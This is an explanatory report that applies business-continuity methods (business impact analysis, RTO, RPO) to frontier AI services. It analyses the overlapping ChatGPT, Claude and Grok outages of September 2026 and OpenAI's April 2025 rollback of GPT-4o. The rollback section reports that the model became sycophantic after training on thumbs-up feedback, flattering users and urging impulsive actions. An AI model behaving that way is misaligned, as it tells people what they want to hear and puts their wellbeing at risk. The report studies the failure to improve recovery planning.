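# Recovery Time and Recovery Point Objectives for Frontier AI Services

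## How a business impact analysis decides what to restore first

A business impact analysis (BIA) is a study of what an organisation loses, hour by hour, when each of its activities stops. Managers use it to decide which activity to restore first, how long the others can wait, and how much recent data the organisation can tolerate losing. The technique belongs to business continuity, the branch of management that prepares organisations for fires, floods, power cuts and computer failures.

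Frontier AI services are the most capable general-purpose AI models currently available and the products that companies build on them. ChatGPT and Claude are the best known. Like any online service, they suffer unplanned outages, but people also stop them deliberately. A provider, customer or government can order a halt, and a provider can carry out a rollback, which replaces the current version of a model or its settings with an earlier one. Continuity planners developed the business impact analysis (BIA) for outages. Whether it also suits halts and rollbacks depends on how the method works and what its users assume.

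### The main standards

*Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) describes the business impact analysis that US federal agencies use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the guide as SP 800-34. The analysis has three steps: finding out which processes a system supports and how long each can be down, identifying the resources needed to resume them, and ranking those resources for recovery.

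Outside the US government, the usual references are standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 22301, *Security and resilience* (2019), contains the requirements for a whole continuity programme. ISO/TS 22317, *Security and resilience* (2021), gives guidance on the impact analysis itself, and ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2025. A committee is reviewing a draft of the next ISO 22301, which will replace the 2019 text.

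CMS's *Risk Management Handbook Volume III Standard 4.4 Contingency Planning* (2014) adapts the NIST approach for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the large agency that runs public health insurance in the United States. It adds the time staff need to catch up once the machines are running again, which the NIST guide describes but does not name.

### Listing activities and estimating losses

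ISO defines an activity as "one or more tasks with a defined output", a definition reproduced in the University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary. Paying invoices and answering customers' questions are both activities. ISO recommends that senior managers first rank the organisation's products and services, and that the analyst then identify the activities that deliver them. Swanson and colleagues instead start with a single information system and ask which processes it supports.

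If an insurer's analyst starts with an activity, such as paying claims, the analysis will list an AI document reader as one of several resources, some of which could stand in for it. An analyst who starts with the document reader may never consider those substitutes.

Analysts next estimate how the loss grows the longer an activity is stopped. Money is the easiest unit, but they also count complaints, idle staff, missed legal duties and damage to reputation. In a hypothetical CMS table for claims processing, effects on more than 1,000 customers become intolerable after 72 hours, media interest and a wave of over 500 complaints after 36, and interest from Congress after 30. All four limits apply to the same activity, so it can wait no longer than the shortest, which is the 30-hour limit for interest from Congress.

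These estimates come from the people who run the activities, and ISO warns that some commonly overstate their needs while others understate them. To counter this, the organisation agrees on types of impact, criteria and time frames before it collects answers, and top management approves the results. ISO also recommends repeating the exercise periodically, for instance every year, and after any significant change. A company whose main AI supplier replaces its models several times a year would repeat it often under this recommendation.

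### Setting the maximum tolerable downtime

The maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) is the longest an activity can be stopped before the harm becomes unacceptable. When loss grows steadily, simple arithmetic gives it:

MTD = B / L

Here L is the loss per hour and B is the total loss the organisation considers unacceptable. For example, if a company loses $20,000 for every hour its order system is down, and its managers set B at $240,000, the MTD is 240,000 / 20,000, or 12 hours.

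Few real losses grow in a straight line. If ℓ(t) is the rate of loss at time t after the stop, the MTD is the time T at which the running total reaches the limit:

∫₀ᵀ ℓ(t) dt = B

Suppose the invented company's customers wait six hours and then begin to cancel, doubling the loss to $40,000 an hour. The first six hours cost $120,000. The company reaches the remaining $120,000 of its tolerable loss in another three hours, so the MTD falls from 12 hours to nine. The date of an outage can matter as much as the hour. CMS tells its planners to record a normal recovery time for each system and separate ones for the busy and quiet parts of the month, quarter or year.

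The formula also doesn't specify who chooses B. Swanson and colleagues define the MTD as the total time that the system's owner or authorising official "is willing to accept", so a named person decides it. The ISO definition in the University of Oxford glossary is the time it would take for adverse impacts "to become unacceptable". This reads more like a forecast, though somebody still has to decide what is unacceptable, and to whom. UK financial regulators have a related idea, the impact tolerance, which a firm sets for each of its important services.

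### Setting recovery objectives

Getting a system running is only part of getting an activity back to normal. Orders have piled up, some records are missing, and staff have to check that everything works. CMS calls the time this takes the work recovery time (WRT) and relates it to the other quantities in one equation:

MTD = RTO + WRT

The recovery time objective (RTO) is the target time for getting the system running again after it stops. If the invented company needs four hours to catch up, its order system has an RTO of 12 − 4 = 8 hours. The four hours are subtracted because the example assumes the $20,000 an hour continues until the company has caught up.

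According to CMS, recovery time is counted from the event, not from when someone finishes assessing the damage or formally declares a disaster. If the company takes one hour to notice the failure and another to diagnose it, it has six of its eight hours left for the repair.

The recovery point objective (RPO) is the maximum amount of recent work, measured in time before the system stopped, that the organisation accepts losing when it restores the system's data. If staff at the invented company can re-enter one hour of orders from emails and paper slips, the RPO is one hour, and the system has to copy its data at least once an hour.

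Swanson and colleagues write that the RPO is not part of the MTD, while CMS treats the MTD as depending on it. Both positions are defensible, because the RPO does not measure time spent waiting, but an older backup leaves more work to redo and so lengthens the WRT. CMS illustrates the effect with a hypothetical function that has an MTD of three days and an RTO of one day. Its only usable backup is four days old, and another day's work builds up during recovery, so staff begin with a backlog of five days' work. A single shift clears one day's work each working day while another day's work arrives, so the backlog is still five days on Friday and falls to three after staff work through the weekend. With two shifts, they finish halfway through the sixth day. CMS counts the limit as met only when staff work three shifts, or two shifts from a backup no more than 24 hours old. Even then, its tables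 show the backlog clearing during the fourth day, which is past the three-day MTD.

The arithmetic behind the example is general. If a backlog Q is waiting, new work arrives at rate a, and staff clear work at rate c, then

WRT = Q / (c − a)

As c approaches a, the time needed to catch up grows without limit. An organisation with no spare capacity can restore its machines within minutes and still miss its MTD.

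The same initials do not always mean the same thing, as a comparison of the definitions shows.

| Quantity | Swanson and colleagues | ISO terms quoted by the University of Oxford |
|---|---|---|
| Longest tolerable stop | MTD: the time the owner will accept | Maximum tolerable period of disruption (MTPD): the time until impacts become unacceptable |
| Target for getting going again | RTO of a system resource | RTO of an activity, at a minimum acceptable capacity |
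| Age of restored data | RPO: the point to which the organisation can recover data | RPO: the point to which it must restore information for the activity to operate |

A further synonym for the MTPD, according to BSI (2024), the British standards body, is the maximum acceptable outage.

The middle row of the table has the largest practical effect. Under the ISO definition, an activity has met its RTO once it is running at a level that managers set in advance as acceptable. A customer-service department that loses its best AI model may therefore count as recovered when it is answering with a weaker model or half its usual staff, even though the lost model is still down under the NIST definition.

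### Dependencies and the final ranking

Systems need other systems. CMS states the resulting rule for shared infrastructure: its RTO cannot be longer than the shortest RTO of any application that runs on it. Planners usually have to be stricter than that, because the application takes time to start once its infrastructure is back. If dependent system i has to be running by time Rᵢ and needs sᵢ hours to start, the system beneath it has to be ready by

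R ≤ minᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ)

The invented company's order system has to be back by hour 8. It takes two hours to restart and test once the customer database is up, so the database is due by hour 6. The database takes an hour to start once the storage network is working, so the network is due by hour 5. An accounts system uses the same database, but it can wait three days, so it doesn't change these deadlines. If the company also has a payment system that needs the database, takes one hour to start and has to be back by hour 4, the database is due by hour 3 and the storage network by hour 2. The company therefore restores the storage network first, even though its customers have never heard of it.

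The analysis sorts every resource by its deadline to produce what Swanson and colleagues call a recovery priority hierarchy. The order can differ from people's intuitions about importance because each resource is ranked by the most urgent thing that needs it.

CMS allows one exception that matters a good deal for AI. A system's RTO can be longer than its function's MTD if the organisation can recover the function without that system. The organisation would then rely on a fallback, which may be staff, fixed rules or a different model. A system's substitutability is how easily the service can continue with another model, another provider or no AI at all. A highly substitutable system can rank low for restoration even when the activity it supports ranks first.

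ISO includes suppliers and partners among the dependencies an analyst must identify, so a company that buys its AI from a provider must list that provider. The company does not control the provider's repairs, but it can negotiate a recovery commitment or pay for a fallback.

### Why shorter objectives cost more

Fast recovery depends on equipment and staff that an organisation pays for before anything fails. CMS's *DR Capability Considerations*, part of the agency's 2026 technical guidance on disaster recovery, describes backup sites ranging from cold to hot. A cold site is a building with power, cooling and network connections, and is the cheapest kind and the slowest to bring into use. A hot site is a complete duplicate of the original that copies data in real time and can take over with little loss and no extra labour. In the agency's recovery tiers, systems with an RTO under a day get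 mirrored components and lose almost no data. Systems that can wait 30 days or more have no backup hardware, only tapes in another location, and their data may be impossible to recover.

Swanson and colleagues plot the trade-off as two curves. The cost of disruption rises with the length of the outage, while the cost of recovery arrangements falls as the RTO lengthens and tape backup can replace a mirrored system. They treat the point where the curves cross as the best balance. However, the total cost is lowest where one more hour of downtime costs as much as it saves in recovery spending, and the curves need not cross there. The chart still shows why an RTO of zero is rarely worth its price.

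For the invented company, cutting the RTO from eight hours to one would save seven hours of loss, or $140,000, in each long outage. If such an outage happens once every two years, the faster arrangement is worth at most $70,000 a year, and the company has to pay for it even in years without an outage.

### The parts of a frontier AI service

A provider runs an AI service as several parts, though it looks like a single thing to users. Any part can fail or be halted while the others keep running.

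A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during its training. The provider keeps them in files and loads copies onto many servers fitted with specialised chips. In most services the weights do not change as people use the model, so a crash erases no recent learning, and the provider can recover by loading the files again. Setting an RPO for weights therefore means choosing which version to restore, and the age of the backup matters little. Rolling back to the version from three months ago loses no customer's work, but it loses any improvements and fixes the provider has made since. Keeping a duplicate ready to run, as at a hot site, is expensive because it needs a second set of chips.

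Safeguards keep the model from assisting with dangerous or prohibited requests. Some are in the weights, because the provider trained the model to refuse. Others are separate programs, such as classifiers (usually smaller models that screen requests and answers) and monitoring systems that look for misuse. A provider can tighten these programs without changing the weights. When a classifier crashes, depending on how the engineers connected it to the model, either the whole service stops or the model keeps answering unscreened while every measure of uptime looks normal.

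The access interface consists of the website, the apps, the login and billing systems, and the programming interface (API) through which customers' own software sends requests. A login fault can lock out every user even when the model is working. The interface is also the easiest place to halt service selectively, since a provider can cut off one customer or one country there and keep serving everyone else.

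User data consists of past conversations, uploaded files, saved preferences and the settings that business customers have written for their own products. The RPO has its ordinary meaning for this data. If the provider restores this morning's copy at noon, users lose the conversations they had in between.

Agents are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They run code, send messages, browse websites and change records, often with a user's own passwords or access keys. A provider or customer can withdraw those tools and leave ordinary chat running. But an agent that stops mid-task may leave a change half-finished, and restoring the provider's data does not reverse what the agent did in somebody else's system. An RPO for agents would have to cover those outside systems, which the provider may be unable to access.

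The dependency rule gives a rough order for restoring these parts. Weights come early because nothing runs without them, and agents come late because they need almost everything else. Safeguards that are separate from the model are harder to place, because the model can technically answer without them. CMS requires recovery to a "trusted state", which means staff must restore and verify all of a system's controls before users regain access. Applied to an AI service, this requirement puts the safeguards before the interface. A provider that reopened the interface first would record a shorter recovery time, but users would have access to the model without those safeguards until they were restored.

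### Four assumptions behind the method

The order system is an easy case because four things are true of it that planners seldom need to write down.

A business impact analysis assumes that stopping is the harm. The ISO vocabulary that the University of Oxford reproduces defines a disruption as an "unplanned, negative deviation" from expected delivery. But the person who orders a halt has planned it, although it may surprise every customer. The loss curve ℓ(t) has the same bias, because it counts the loss from each hour of downtime but leaves out any harm the system would have done by running during that hour. For an order system, that harm is close to zero.

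Planners also assume that restoring a service is good, and that sooner is better. An RTO sets the latest time for restoring it, but the method sets no earliest time. After a halt, the people in charge usually also need a restart condition, something that must be shown to be true before the system may run again, for example that engineers have found and removed a fault. If an eight-hour RTO runs out before the condition is met, the BIA has no rule for deciding whether to restart or wait.

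A business impact analysis (BIA) also relies on failures being visible, because the recovery clock starts at the event and somebody has to be able to say when that was. CMS concedes that this can be hard even with conventional systems, since one user's complaint to the help desk looks trivial and only several together suggest a fault in the system as a whole. AI services are prone to silent degradation, in which the AI keeps answering on time but its answers get worse. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) note in *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response*, another NIST publication, that organisations have historically used the BIA to set requirements for availability. They propose extending it to integrity and confidentiality, which would cover corrupted and leaked information. An analyst could then record the impact of wrong answers, but it would still be hard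 to find the hour at which the answers went wrong and to choose a version from before then.

The last assumption is that people know the restored state is sound. With business records they can often check, by comparing totals or matching orders against payments. The 2026 guidance from CMS defines WRT more narrowly than the 2014 handbook did, as the maximum time needed to verify the system and the integrity of its data, which assumes that checking takes a predictable amount of time. For model weights, the easy check is to compare files, but this proves only that the provider loaded the intended version, not that the version behaves well. It may contain a flaw that nobody noticed while it was in service, or one that users have since learned to exploit. Finding out takes testing, and nobody can be sure in advance how much. For the invented company, if the tests after a restart take 13 hours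 and the MTD is 12, the equation gives an RTO of minus one hour, so even an instant repair would exceed the MTD.

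## The outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Grok (SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX) all failed for many users within the same few hours. Walker wrote that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that single outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Nobody had ordered a halt, so these were the kind of failure that planners devised the business impact analysis (BIA) to address.

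### The sequence of failures

Anthropic posted its first notice at 13:23 UTC (6:23 a.m. in California and 9:23 a.m. in New York). SpaceXAI began investigating Grok at 13:30, according to WIRED. OpenAI's problems started more than an hour later.

| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Duration | Products with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | 2 h 53 min | Website, API, Claude Code, Claude Cowork |
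| Grok | 13:30 | 17:05 | 3 h 35 min | Website, apps, API in two US regions, Grok on X |
| ChatGPT and Codex: routing error | 14:43 | 15:17 | 34 min | 15 parts of ChatGPT, 4 of Codex |
| ChatGPT and Codex: whole incident | 14:43 | 16:55 | 2 h 12 min | As above |

Claude Code and Codex write and edit software, and Claude Cowork carries out office tasks. The count of OpenAI's components comes from *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026), a note for the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group.

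Anthropic found the cause quickly but took much longer to fix it. It announced the cause at 13:41 and a fix at 16:06, according to the status updates reproduced in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). The models recovered at different times, and by 15:25 only Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had problems. Claude Sonnet 5 was not on Anthropic's list of affected models, although WIRED noted that it seemed to have brief trouble shortly after 16:00. Customers whose software could switch between Claude models therefore probably had a working fallback for most of the outage.

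OpenAI's outage plausibly ended either at 15:17, when engineers fixed the routing error, or at 16:55, when OpenAI closed the incident. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) describes a period of elevated errors after the fix. When OpenAI closed the incident, it warned that some people who controlled Codex remotely might have to pair their phones with it again, a small example of work recovery time (WRT). Among outside trackers, IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) dates the fix to 15:17, while Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) dates it to 15:50, a 33-minute difference that is almost as long as the routing error itself.

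Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' records and found that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. That figure counts OpenAI's whole incident, and the overlap falls to 34 minutes if only the routing error is counted. Some people also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google never acknowledged an incident and its service history lists none for that day, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

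### What the companies gave as causes

OpenAI attributed its outage to the routing error, and Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without saying which infrastructure. SpaceXAI said its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had suffered an outage. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) pointed out that the company did not disclose the cause. OpenAI later published a write-up of its incident, but Anthropic and SpaceXAI do not appear to have added to their short statements. No company has confirmed a common cause.

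WIRED found no reported outages that day at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Cloudflare. A fault at a shared internet provider is the usual explanation when several online services fail together. Cloudflare also told ITPro that its services were operating normally (*Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*).

The case for a link between Grok and Claude alone is stronger. Anthropic rents computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus data centres, and Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing in which the price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The two services failed within seven minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. However, Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it has not said whether the Memphis failure affected Claude. If it did, customers who kept Grok as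 a fallback for Claude had two suppliers that depended on the same site.

Some people on X suggested that users who had lost Claude and Grok then overloaded ChatGPT. This fits the order of events, since ChatGPT failed 73 minutes after Grok. But a routing error can also overload a service without any extra users. OpenAI (2026) explained that on 14 July a change to its traffic routing sent too many requests to a small part of its capacity, and some people could not load ChatGPT for about 40 minutes. Once engineers found and reversed the change, the service recovered in about a minute.

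OpenAI's other accounts from 2026 suggest that a provider can repair its own mistakes faster than a supplier's. On 4 March, an internal scheduling system ran a large batch of queued actions at once, which reduced the capacity available to models for about 30 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). On 23 July, failed network maintenance at an outside infrastructure provider caused errors for 6 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI had begun to recover after three and a half hours when the supplier's automatic defences against malicious traffic set off a second wave of failures (OpenAI, 2026). A recovery time objective (RTO) of one hour looks realistic for faults like those of 4 March and 14 July, but OpenAI could not have guaranteed it on 23 July.

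### Which work stopped and how long it could wait

The outages interrupted chat, coding tools and programs that call the models automatically, on a working morning in the United States. Few organisations have published what they did in response, but the technology office at Duke University in North Carolina keeps a public incident log, Duke IT's *AI* (2026). Staff confirmed the OpenAI fault at 15:11 UTC, 28 minutes after it began, and said there was no estimated repair time. At 15:29, about two hours after Anthropic's first notice, they added that Claude had problems too. They directed people to the service desk and did not name a substitute. They closed the incident at 18:33, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI had closed its own.

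Smaller firms may take longer to notice an outage. *OpenAI major outage on September 25, 2026* (2026), by NoCrash, which sells monitoring, describes how automated tasks in products built on OpenAI's models usually stall without an alert, and the owner hears about it from a confused customer. Those unnoticed minutes count against the RTO. An outage can also disrupt more work for an agent than for a chat user. Tauschek points out that one failed agent request may represent minutes of work, several tool calls and some half-finished changes.

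Whether an outage of this length is tolerable depends on how quickly people can catch up afterwards. Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers' messages. Messages arrive at a rate of a per hour, the program can answer c per hour, and every customer waits. An outage of T hours leaves a backlog of aT messages. Putting that backlog into the previous section's equations for WRT and the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) gives

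RTO = MTD × (1 − a/c)

If 600 messages arrive each hour, the program can answer 900 an hour, and the MTD is two hours, the RTO is 2 × (1 − 600/900) hours, or 40 minutes. The next table compares that program with two other uses. All the limits in it are invented but plausible for an ordinary business.

| Use | MTD | Time to catch up | RTO | Outages that exceeded the RTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat for drafting and research | 8 hours | 1 hour | 7 hours | None |
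| Coding assistant | 6 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | None |
| Program answering customers | 2 hours | Up to 80 minutes | 40 minutes | Claude and Grok |

The 34-minute routing error was within the shop's 40-minute limit, but the Claude outage lasted more than four times that limit. If the shop's requests kept failing until OpenAI closed its incident, ChatGPT's outage exceeded the limit too. In the other two uses, staff can write or program without the AI for a morning, so even Grok's outage was tolerable.

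### Promised and delivered availability

Providers measure reliability as uptime, the percentage of time that a service works. Anthropic (2026) reported uptime of 99.36% for the Claude website, 99.46% for the API and 99.38% for Claude Code over the 90 days to 26 August 2026. The API figure amounts to almost 12 hours of downtime, or about 47 hours a year at the same rate.

OpenAI has reported uptime of 99.97% for its APIs, 99.94% for Codex and 99.26% for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure is lower than that of any of its 16 components, so it probably counts all the time when at least one of them was down. The uptime for conversations alone was 99.95%. At that rate, someone who only chats would lose about four hours a year, compared with 65 at the overall ChatGPT rate. OpenAI warns that its figures are averages across models, types of error and subscription levels, so a particular customer may have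 higher or lower uptime.

A provider can promise a minimum uptime in its contract, usually with a partial refund if it falls short. A promise of 99.9%, for example, allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and the Claude outage alone lasted about four times that long. But Tauschek notes that such credits don't keep employees or applications working. They are also small compared with the losses in a BIA. The invented company from the previous section loses $20,000 an hour when its order system stops. If that system had run on Claude, the outage would have cost the company about $58,000. A 10% refund on a monthly AI bill of $10,000 would have returned $1,000.

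Ookla, whose website Downdetector collects complaints about outages, counted six days of high disruption to AI platforms in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026). A day counts when complaints about a service exceed ten times its daily median. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) attributes 39 of the 51 days to Claude. Claude received almost no complaints in early 2025, so some of the increase may come from its growing number of users.

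### Incident length and impact

The longest incidents are often the least important. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 24 November 2026* (2026) lists one that lasted 164 hours and 37 minutes. For almost all of that time, the problem was that the Claude add-in had disappeared from Excel, Word and PowerPoint for people with personal Microsoft accounts, mainly on Macs. Work and school accounts did not appear to be affected, and many affected users could still use Claude in the web versions of the programs. Counting the whole incident as downtime would put Claude's availability for November at only 77%. Two other faults occurred during the same incident, in the models Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic deployed fixes within about eight minutes each time, but these faults probably mattered more to companies whose software calls those models.

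OpenAI's records have the same problem. Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) calculates that OpenAI had an incident open for 54% of the hours in June 2026 but only 6% in September, the month of the triple outage. Much of the June total came from more than 11 days of degraded service in US government workspaces. According to another Pingoru page, an incident of almost ten hours in October affected only people starting new ChatGPT Work threads in the latest version of the desktop app. That page puts OpenAI's total downtime since late January at about 39 hours, whereas Pingoru's monthly figures since April add up to 936 hours with an incident open.

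The outage of 25 September lasted only 56 minutes, but Prismix's *Issues with Codex* (2026) rated it critical. After 21 minutes, OpenAI announced that Codex users could log in with an API key, a code that identifies a customer's software. Those who had a key could resume work about half an hour before everyone else. An incident record gives the length of an outage but not the rate of loss ℓ(t), which depends on what each customer was using and whether there was a workaround.

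### Keeping a second provider

Many companies plan to switch to a second provider when their main one fails. How well this protects them against outages depends mostly on how often both providers fail together. A second provider also helps if a model is deliberately withdrawn, as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were in June 2026.

Suppose that each provider is down a fraction p of the time, and that a fraction β of this downtime has a shared cause that stops both. The fraction of time when both are down is approximately

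βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 0.5%, close to the figure for Anthropic's API, a company with one provider has about 44 hours of downtime a year. With two providers that fail independently, β is zero and both are down for only 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of the downtime is shared, both are down for about 4.6 hours, of which 4.4 come from shared causes. Adding a third provider with the same shared weakness would cut downtime by about ten minutes a year, while halving the shared fraction would cut it by more than two hours. This is a reason to find out what the providers have in common before paying for another one.

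How surprising the September overlap was depends on what counts as down. If three services are each down 0.5% of the time independently, all three are down together for about four seconds a year, and chance would take some 1,400 years to produce 93 minutes of overlap. But trackers list OpenAI's incident as minor, and minor incidents are common. If all three services had incidents open 6% of the time, as Pingoru found for OpenAI in September, chance alone would produce nearly two hours of triple overlap every year. Outages also cluster in working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers make changes, which makes overlap more likely. Of the 14 incidents that Anthropic listed from 13 to 24 August, ten began between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. in New York. The overlap is therefore weak evidence of a common cause, and Anthropic's lease with SpaceX is a better reason to suspect one. The same three services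 may also have failed in one window on 2 June 2026, but the evidence is thin. It comes from PulseAugur's *AI outages highlight need for multi-provider gateway architecture* (2026), which summarises a developer's post.

Shared dependencies are easy to overlook. Tauschek recounts that in June 2025 a faulty policy update at Google Cloud caused errors for about three hours, and that several Cloudflare services also failed because they relied on storage that went down with it. A customer who had bought from both companies was still exposed to a single fault. Two products from one AI provider can share even more dependencies. On 25 July 2026, an incompatible update disrupted an internal login service at OpenAI, causing errors in ChatGPT, its API and Codex at the same time. ChatGPT is therefore a poor fallback for Codex. Financial regulators have a similar concern about suppliers on which many banks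 depend.

Even providers with nothing in common can fail together if customers overload the one that is still working. A program that retries each failed request three times sends four requests where it would normally send one. Tauschek warns that if thousands of programs then switch automatically to the same alternative, they can overload it just as it becomes the industry's backup. Companies can reduce the risk by limiting retries and queuing less urgent requests. They can also reserve capacity with a second provider, but they pay for it all year.

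Switching also takes time. If the 44 hours of annual downtime came as 22 two-hour outages, taking ten minutes to notice each one and switch would add up to 3.7 hours a year, far more than the 13 minutes in the independent case. Ticong suggests rehearsing the switch by temporarily removing the main model and checking that employees can finish the same task without asking for new access or rebuilding their instructions. Tauschek adds that a company should test the backup with its real prompts, tools and safety rules, because models are not interchangeable.

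During a shared failure, only a fallback that needs neither provider will help. A company can queue the work, run a smaller model on its own computers, or return to a manual process if staff still know how to do it.

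## Returning ChatGPT to an earlier model in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI returned ChatGPT's main model to an earlier version because its answers had become too flattering. AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. It was less obvious than the outages of September 2026, when services stopped answering, because ChatGPT kept answering. The recovery point for a database is the date of the copy that staff restore, but it is harder to define for a model. OpenAI's rollback left some of the damage in place.

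### From release to rollback

The model was GPT-4o, the default for most people in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and barely announced it. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics and a "more proactive" manner. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The order in which users got the old version back comes from The Decoder (2025).

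| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | The full rollback begins |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the earlier version by morning, and paying users are due to get it later that day |

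On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the written instructions that a provider places before every conversation, to reduce much of the harm quickly. Engineers can edit this text without loading a different model. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

The update caused silent degradation on the largest AI service in the world. ChatGPT counted as available throughout because it kept responding on time, even though its answers were flattering. A business customer with a recovery time objective (RTO) of one hour for ChatGPT would have recorded no failure. Yet OpenAI wrote that the update had fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and validated people's doubts, and that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health.

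### What the tests before release missed

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The new signal and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

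The finished model then did well on OpenAI's sets of test questions, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, while sycophancy put ordinary users at risk. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up data, the same kind of data that had skewed the training, so it was poorly suited to revealing sycophancy.

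Only the staff who spent time talking to the model noticed anything, and some of them reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed those impressions against good test results, released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

The model failed to meet a standard OpenAI had already written down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, had an entire section against sycophancy. Without a test for that section, a model could violate it and still pass testing. OpenAI has since promised to add such a test and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good.

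### Three recovery points

A restored AI service can combine a model from one date with user data from another, while the effects the model has already had outside the service correspond to neither date. An organisation therefore needs to consider three recovery points, one each for the model, the user data and those outside effects.

The first is the version of the model and its settings, which include the system prompt, the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, and the software that directs each request to a server. According to OpenAI, the last update to GPT-4o before the faulty one was on 27 March, so the restored version was probably about a month old. When OpenAI restored it, users lost the newer training data and the improvements in science and mathematics. OpenAI could not simply remove the thumbs-up signal and keep the other changes, because training had blended them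 all into one set of weights.

User data and unfinished agent work have their own recovery point. OpenAI reported no lost conversations in April, so this part of the rollback fully succeeded by the usual measure. However, the newest data is not always the best to restore. The flattering answers stayed in people's chat histories, and a model that continues an old chat reads the earlier messages first. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's stored memories of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A cautious engineer might want to restore data from before the fault, but users would want to keep everything they had written.

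Agents can lose work in a less visible way. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to save money when someone resumed a session after more than an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the software should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. The agent kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed that it was forgetful and repeated itself. Their conversations and files were still there, so an RPO that covers only stored data would have missed the loss, even though the agent needed its reasoning to carry on sensibly.

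Actions already taken in the world have no recovery point that a provider can restore. If someone resigned from a job on 26 April because ChatGPT had praised the idea, the rollback three days later did not reverse the resignation. A rollback also cannot unsend an email that an agent has sent. Customers may be able to use their own records to undo some changes, such as edits to a program, but they first have to find those changes. Providers can best protect users by acting beforehand. In September 2025 OpenAI added a principle to its Model Spec that agents should minimize irreversible actions, disclose them, and prefer reversible ones. This limits the damage that a rollback cannot undo, if the faulty version still follows the principle.

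### What an earlier version may lack

Returning to an older model may remove recent safeguards, just as restoring an older copy of a database loses recent records. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's main models, to recognise people in mental or emotional distress and respond better to them. The company had trained this ability into the weights, so returning to the September version would have removed it.

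OpenAI also used a router, a program that passes sensitive parts of a conversation to a more suitable model. From October, the router sent users in acute distress to the updated GPT-5 Instant if they had selected a model without step-by-step reasoning. Because the router is separate from the model's weights, engineers can keep it running when they roll a model back. Before choosing a recovery point, they need to know which safeguards are built into the model version and would change with a rollback.

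Restoring an earlier model can also disrupt software that engineers have adapted to its successor. Anthropic starts adjusting Claude Code weeks before each new model is released, because every model behaves slightly differently. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so in April 2026 the company added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and text between the agent's actions to 25 words. A later test found that the instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Engineers who restore an old model but keep instructions written for its successor risk a similar drop in performance.

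In December 2024 Anthropic found that Claude occasionally dropped the most likely next word when it ran on Google's AI chips, and patched the problem. In August 2025 engineers replaced the patch with what they believed was a proper repair. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that this exposed a deeper bug the patch had been masking. The safest recovery point is therefore a complete set of weights, instructions and supporting software that has already run together.

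OpenAI's programming interface (API) has offered dated versions of models as well as a name that always refers to the newest one. A company that builds on a dated version can choose when to switch and test its software first. ChatGPT users had no such choice in April 2025, and OpenAI moved them together to the new model and back to the earlier one.

### The faults that lowered Claude's quality in 2025

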